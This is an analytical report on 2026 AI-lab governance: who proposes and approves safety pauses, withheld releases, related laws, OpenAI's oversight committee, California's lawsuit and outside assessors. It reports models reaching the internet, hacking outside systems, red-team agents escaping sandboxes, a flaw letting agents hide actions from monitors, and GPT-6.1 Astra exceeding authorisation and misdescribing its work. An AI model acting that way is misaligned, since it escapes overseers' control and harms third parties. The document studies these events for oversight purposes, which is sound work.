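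### The 30-minute pause rule

OpenAI also announced a standing rule in August that lets people well below the chief executive stop work. Software detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system flagging worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

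Unlike the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, an engineer paged at 3 a.m. needs only doubt, not proof of danger, to stop the work. The rule also appears to settle disagreements in favour of a pause. If the research team believes the alarm is false but the security team has doubts, there is no conclusive answer, so the work stops.

Under OpenAI's rule, the teams "are expected to" pause the activity, which is weaker than requiring them to, and OpenAI did not specify who may restart the work or on what evidence. The two half-hours can add up to an hour, and a model that can find new security flaws on its own may do a lot in that time.

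A real case came about a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training found a way to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the flag was a highest-priority alert, the teams should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach. It continued for about two and three-quarter hours. The failed automatic shutdown does not fully explain the delay, because the rule relies on people. Perhaps nobody saw the alert in time, or those who saw it had no working way to stop the run.

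OpenAI has since tried to fix both problems. Its September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alert. By November it had also built a central system called Control Room, which must grant permission before a model produces an answer. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that a model stops producing answers within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. A second model that monitors the training can also order a stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again, so a technical failure pauses frontier research instead of letting it run unsupervised.

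### The September pause

After the 20 September breach, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It told the public on 25 September, in a technical report. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote on X that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems.

Reports disagree about the cause of the pause. Kahn connects it to the model that reached the internet on 20 September. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, connects it to OpenAI's disclosures that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September, which supports Kahn's account. The government incidents may still have made the pause longer or stricter.

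OpenAI stated two conditions for restarting: confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). An outsider could at least compare these conditions with what the company later reported, which would be harder if it had promised only to resume when it felt confident.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI hadn't known about. The company fixed the flaws, cut the training environments off from the internet and resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's report that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity".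 This standard is lower than having no route at all, but perhaps more realistic.

These findings are unusually good evidence that a restraint was warranted, because OpenAI looked for dangerous flaws during the pause and found several. They also cast doubt on the decision to restart the large run on 28 August. OpenAI based the restart on new security requirements, but a model got past its network restrictions 23 days later. Whoever approved the restart had either missed the gap or underestimated it. The evidence for lifting the restraint was probably too weak.

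OpenAI disclosed the October restart three weeks later, in a post of 23 October titled *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. These may not have been the repairs that ended the pause, but outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of both.

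### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done.

Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. This is a rare but vague public clue about who proposed a restraint. The researchers could have been on Jain's staff or on the team that trained the model, and they may or may not have gone through the Safety Advisory Group.

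Jain announced the decision, but she may not have made it. Altman could have delegated it to her, which would have given her, as head of safety systems, real power over releases. Or he could have made it himself and left the announcement to her because she was best able to explain it.

The decision may have been easier than it looks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models but did not stay within its limits reliably enough. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for the decision. It had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and customers could keep using that model. Who decides would be tested much harder if the safety staff feared a model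 that customers loved.

### Anthropic and Meta

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies and organisations access so they could use the model to repair important software. Anthropic stated in the system card, a safety report released with the model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision to withhold the model.

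Because the restraint fell outside the policy, the policy's approval rules do not show who made the decision. The company also went further than its rules required, which shows the limits of judging a developer by its standing rules. In June, Anthropic ended the restraint by releasing a safer version of the model. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". A sceptic might add that a limited release also suits a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and that calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is.

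Anthropic's second restraint followed two incidents that it reported in late July. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. It disclosed the training pause only at the end of August, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

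That delay affected how the press compared the two companies. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two companies as diverging, with Anthropic now the more confident one. Anthropic's suspension of some training had begun in late July and lasted several weeks, so it was probably still in effect when Anthropic made its statement, or had ended just before. The suspension was consistent with the statement, because suspending some training is a smaller step than pausing the most capable models altogether. The companies' conduct was more alike than the announcements that Axios compared.

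By contrast, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week November delay in advance and gave it an end date, so outsiders could at least see whether the company kept to it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series because of safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and it was a convenient example for that argument. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could in practice decide whether the company adopts or lifts any restraint.

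### How far to trust the record

The public accounts of 2026 mention hardly anyone who proposed or approved a restraint, apart from the unnamed researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the table lists who made each restraint public.

| Start | Restraint | Who made it public | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Anthropic | Release of a safer version in June |
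| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down its container service and suspends risky runs | OpenAI | Job-by-job restart under new controls |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Pachocki, after a hint from Dalton | Two weeks of security work |
| Late July | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and some training | Anthropic | Not known |
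| 7 August | OpenAI limits internal work on Astra | OpenAI | New safeguards, then a release with limited cyber access |
| By 18 August | OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | OpenAI | New security requirements, 28 August |
| By mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Zuckerberg | Not known |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and running its most capable models | OpenAI and Carroll | Repairs, red-teaming and a block on internet access, 1 October |
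| 28 September (announced) | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | *Wall Street Journal*, then Jain | Nothing announced at the time |

Executives and employees spoke for the companies, and no board committee announced any of these restraints. As far as outsiders can tell, management both proposed and ratified them. Executives adopted several costly restraints in six months. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This record counts against the view that a developer will never hold back unless an independent body forces it to.

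However, three of the restraints at OpenAI and one at Anthropic came in unusual circumstances, after models had broken into other people's systems or escaped onto the internet. By then the executives had to worry about regulators, customers and journalists, so even a chief executive who cared little for safety might have ordered a pause. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is better evidence that a company will act without such pressure, because it came before the summer's incidents. OpenAI also limited Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests, but it was already under scrutiny when it did so.

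Employees may also have put pressure on OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. This is his guess, but it fits what happened in 2023, when staff overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Employees who are hard to replace can have a kind of veto that no framework includes. It won't reliably favour caution, because how they use it depends on what they want at the time.

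The record includes almost no restraints that someone proposed and an executive refused. Suppose the safety staff at one company propose ten restraints and the chief executive approves four, while the staff at another propose four and the chief executive approves them all. Both companies announce four restraints, and outsiders would give them equal credit. To judge whether the first company's chief executive should ratify restraints, one would need to know about the six refusals. A refusal may become public if an employee resigns over it or a court orders the company to hand over its files, but only the more dramatic cases become public this way.

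Outside assessors could fill part of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its safety work from the inside. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. Those records might show how often staff followed the 30-minute rule.

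The assessors are less well placed to learn about refused proposals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well deter a researcher whose call for a pause was unsuccessful from contacting them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. California's lawsuit against the company, filed that same month, may reveal more, because a court can compel OpenAI to produce messages that its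 assessors cannot read.

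## Legal duties and agreements with governments

Most laws on frontier AI require a developer to have and follow a procedure for managing risk, but let the developer choose who proposes a restraint and who ratifies it. OpenAI is the exception, because in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring, on terms that included a committee with the power to halt its releases.

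| Text | Whom it covers | In effect from | Who proposes a restraint | Who ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | August 2025 | Not fixed, but a separate risk executive assesses the danger | Not fixed, but a board committee oversees the process |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | January 2026 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
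| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Delaware company law | Directors of Delaware companies | Long-standing | Not fixed | The board, which may delegate |
| OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware | OpenAI | October 2025 | Not fixed | Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release |
| White House accord | Six companies | September 2026 | Not fixed | A board committee has a role, but no court can enforce it |

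### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

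The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. It distinguishes the directors who supervise a company from the executives who run it, because some European companies put them on separate boards and others put them on the same board.

- Oversight goes to a committee of the supervising directors, or to another suitable independent body. It watches over the company's process for assessing and reducing risk.
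- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They have to manage it.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, whose job includes risk assessment. This person must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the supervising directors whether the whole process is adequate. Outside auditors help where appropriate.

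A company that divides the work this way is presumed to comply. It may divide the work differently if it can justify doing so. Smaller companies have lighter requirements.

The ban on combining the third job with product work comes closer than anything else in these laws to Fama and Jensen's separation of roles. It guarantees that at least one senior person assesses the danger without also being responsible for a launch date. But that person is still part of the executive leadership and may report to the same chief executive as the head of product.

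The code does not specify who makes the most important decision, whether a model's risks are acceptable. A head of research who owns the risk could make it, and the board committee could oversee the process without ever voting on a model. Each signatory must describe its arrangements in a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator at least learns who makes the decision.

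Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Under the code, companies should have a culture in which staff can challenge decisions, and they must not retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities. These provisions do not entitle staff who propose a restraint to a decision on it.

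### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, and describe the governance practices that ensure these reviews happen. A company could satisfy both requirements by writing that the chief executive decides alone.

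The law does more for people who want to report a danger. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, update the person who reported it every month, and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers or directors accused of wrongdoing don't receive the reports about themselves. Researchers therefore have a legally protected way to warn the board, which the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch did not have. But the directors may not hear until March about a danger reported in January, and by then the model could have been on sale for weeks.

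SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company uses outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. Companies must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 the watchdog group Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law essentially lets a company choose its own safety plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

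Penalties for breaking a published framework also give a company a reason to publish a weaker one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, makes this complaint about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53. Unlike OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, and does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. If the penalties apply only to the newer document, SB 53 does least to enforce OpenAI's clearest rules about who recommends and who decides.

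OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. Developers will have to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amendments removed a prohibition, included in the bill that legislators first passed in June 2025, on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition would have left each company to decide who judged whether a risk was unreasonable, but it would have given a safety group a legal argument against a launch.

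### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The board therefore has the final power to ratify every release, but boards can and do delegate nearly all such decisions to executives. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information.

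Under a doctrine that began with the *Caremark* case in 1996, directors can be liable for breaching their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. These claims almost always failed for two decades, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time for discussing it. The 2021 Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives also have a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

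For an AI developer, catastrophic misuse of a model is probably a central risk in this sense. A prudent board would want a committee for it, regular reports, and a rule that serious warnings reach the directors. But the doctrine does not require the board to approve releases, and directors who hear a warning, consider it honestly and accept the risk will usually not be liable. The doctrine also protects the company rather than the public. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Somebody injured by a model would have to sue on other grounds.

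Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A chief executive who gives up profit to protect outsiders is therefore doing part of the job and isn't betraying the shareholders.

The balancing duty allows directors to restrain capabilities but hardly requires them to. Directors satisfy it by making an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, provided some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 therefore allowed many more investors to sue. Most investors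 buy shares to make money, so they may be more likely to complain of too much restraint than of too little.

### OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits on behalf of the people those nonprofits are meant to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This gave two attorneys general standing to negotiate with OpenAI on behalf of people who would never own shares in it.

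According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's December 2024 plan was for an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit for philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. Under the final terms of the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

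Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, committee members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the usual duty to balance the two, which it replaces in the decisions where they would most often conflict.

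The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. An approval right would normally mean that nothing goes ahead until the committee agrees. But the memorandum describes this right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release. Delaware's summary also refers to a power to require measures, which the committee has to decide to use, so a release goes ahead if it does nothing. The contract should settle whether a release needs the committee's approval, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published it.

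It is also unclear how far the right extends into training and internal use. The power to halt applies to "the release of models or AI systems", while the approval right covers safety practices in development and deployment. On a broad reading, the committee could refuse to let a dangerous test or training run continue. This matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

Neither state's terms require anyone to propose a restraint. The committee can act on its own initiative, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all the company's board meetings and receive whatever the directors receive. This arrangement works only if management tells the directors enough. The terms do not give the Safety Advisory Group or any employee the right to put a proposal before the committee.

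### Whether the committee uses its power

When OpenAI restructured, critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its authority. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

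In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a board committee has held back an AI company's models. Like the Israeli boards, the committee seems to exert much of its influence by asking questions. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for short delays that mattered little to them. Nobody knows what would happen if it refused a model that the company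 depended on for its next year of revenue.

The committee's independence is also incomplete. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The terms required a second such director by late October. The two directors who had joined both boards since the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. Under the mission-only rule, directors must disregard the stake's value, though a court would struggle to establish whether they had.

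Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors. The nonprofit's board may be responsible for any lack of staff. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

The terms are enforceable in a way that OpenAI's own framework is not. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. It doesn't need the attorney general's consent, but the requirement makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly. Some groups want stronger terms. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations urged the attorney general to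 revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. No court has ruled on the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", broke its own internal policies, and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It attributes this conduct to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, and says the company admitted to losing control of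 agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. If the state can prove that, the failure began when restraints should have been proposed, before anyone could refuse one.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had found. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

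Not For Private Gain summarises OpenAI's own disclosures about some of the events behind the complaint. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. So at least once, somebody considered a restraint and decided against it. It is not known who had the final say, or whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about either event before the attack. If OpenAI had a rule that an evaluation stays stopped after a breakout until someone outside the testing team approves its return, that person would have had to review the decision to resume on 7 July.

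The suit claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by misleading the public about its safety controls. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Neither claim is that OpenAI broke the October 2025 terms. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but other ways of counting could produce a far higher figure. A court order could matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to get someone's approval before running dangerous tests.

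The investigations may also uncover the refused proposals missing from the public record. In an August letter published by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general demanded all of OpenAI's materials on oversight of its evaluations and on any internal concerns, complaints or recommendations about safety measures.

Private groups are trying a similar approach against the whole industry. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on California's law against unfair business practices, and names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The courts may therefore set standards of internal oversight that the legislature left to the companies.

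### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The arrangement resembles what American law requires for listed companies' accounts, where managers maintain financial controls, a board audit committee oversees them, and an outside firm audits the results. Financial auditors cannot veto a transaction, but they have influence because a listed company needs audited accounts and they can refuse to sign. An AI safety auditor would have similar influence only if regulators, insurers or large customers insisted on a clean report before dealing with a developer. Under a voluntary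 accord, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can presumably ignore them or hire another auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Amodei had pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, ITPro reported, and did not mention Altman's promise.

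The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of that promise. Their scope is fairly narrow:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did.
- METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents.
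- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under the published terms, no assessor can delay a training run or block a release, and none has a formal right to propose a restraint to the Safety and Security Committee. Goodfire comes closest to proposing, because researchers who receive its findings could act on them during a run. The others influence OpenAI mainly by publishing. Their role is what Fama and Jensen call monitoring, much of it after the fact.

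They do not fully control what they publish, either. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

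OpenAI has reasons for such limits. Its weights and training methods are valuable to thieves, and an assessor who published details of a security flaw could do harm. But the limits also let OpenAI influence what it is judged on. The same concern arose earlier, when METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack. In a September letter citing the *New York Times*, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) said OpenAI had dictated the terms of that examination and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

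A clinical trial's data monitoring committee is in a much stronger position than OpenAI's assessors because it sees results that the sponsor has not seen. The assessors see a selection of what the company already has, so executives can always answer that the assessors lack the full picture. If the assessors' findings went directly to the Safety and Security Committee, before management edited them, the committee would have its own evidence and the assessors would reach someone with the power to act on it.

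None of the four initial assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments or who overrules whom in release decisions. Transluce may get closer to these questions in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks. Transluce would then see how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions.

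## Expert surveys, ratings and proposed designs

The European code gives separate responsibilities to product executives, a risk executive, auditors and a board committee. AI safety specialists already favoured most of these roles in 2023, when the leading developers did not appear to have them.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what the most ambitious AI developers should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them responded (55.4%). About half of the respondents worked for AI developers, and most of the others worked for universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Five of the statements concern who should restrain a developer.

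| Developers should... | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions about development and release | 84.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 38 |
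| Have a permanent board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 38 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2% and only one statement failed to win a majority. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. An expert could support pausing for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities while setting the threshold so high that no pause would ever happen.

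The statements also don't specify who should ratify a restraint. The two-person rule comes closest, but two managers who report to the same chief executive would satisfy it. The board risk committee would oversee risk management, which doesn't necessarily include approving releases.

Developers' staff supported pausing less strongly than other respondents did, averaging 1.36 against 1.91 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They also supported internal audit less strongly (1.12 against 1.55) but supported a board risk committee more strongly (1.61 against 1.08). None of these differences was statistically significant, and with groups this small they could easily be due to chance.

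Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and acknowledge favouring specialists in AI safety and governance. They suggest that future surveys include people from aviation and nuclear power, who have worked under such arrangements. The answers also predate OpenAI's failed attempt to replace its chief executive, so they are better evidence of experts' hopes for these bodies than of what the bodies can do.

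### How raters score decision-making

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means its commitment is exemplary. Governance counts for a quarter of the total score, and decision-making counts for a quarter of the governance score.

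The decision-making score is the average of the ratings on four criteria. The raters checked whether the company names an owner for each risk, whether a risk committee of managers meets regularly, whether there is a protocol for go/no-go decisions, and whether staff know how to escalate an incident.

| Developer | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go protocol | Escalation | Decision-making |
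|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 54% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 28% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |

The high scores for go/no-go protocols show that most companies have written down who decides and on what basis, but not that the decision-maker is independent. OpenAI earned 75% with a protocol that lets its leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group, and a company whose chief executive decided alone under clear criteria could presumably score as high.

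Other headings cover the separation between advisers and deciders. Under those, OpenAI scored 90% each for its advisory group and its board committee, but only 50% for having people who can challenge management. Its overall governance score was 35%, compared with 49% for Anthropic, 38% for G42 and 12% for Google DeepMind.

Two of these results should be read with caution. G42 came first for decision-making, but SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The raters could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer in that version was meant to make risky decisions or challenge them, and version 3.4 still gives the officer both roles.

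The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a newer rating based on broader evidence. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. The other four companies, including xAI, failed. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, based mostly on public documents and reporting, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies also completed a survey.

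On governance, both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second among the developers they both cover. This excludes G42, which the institute did not grade. The institute graded OpenAI only one step above Google DeepMind, while SaferAI scored OpenAI far above Google DeepMind. The partial agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the raters read many of the same documents and would miss the same unpublished facts.

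### What a score cannot show

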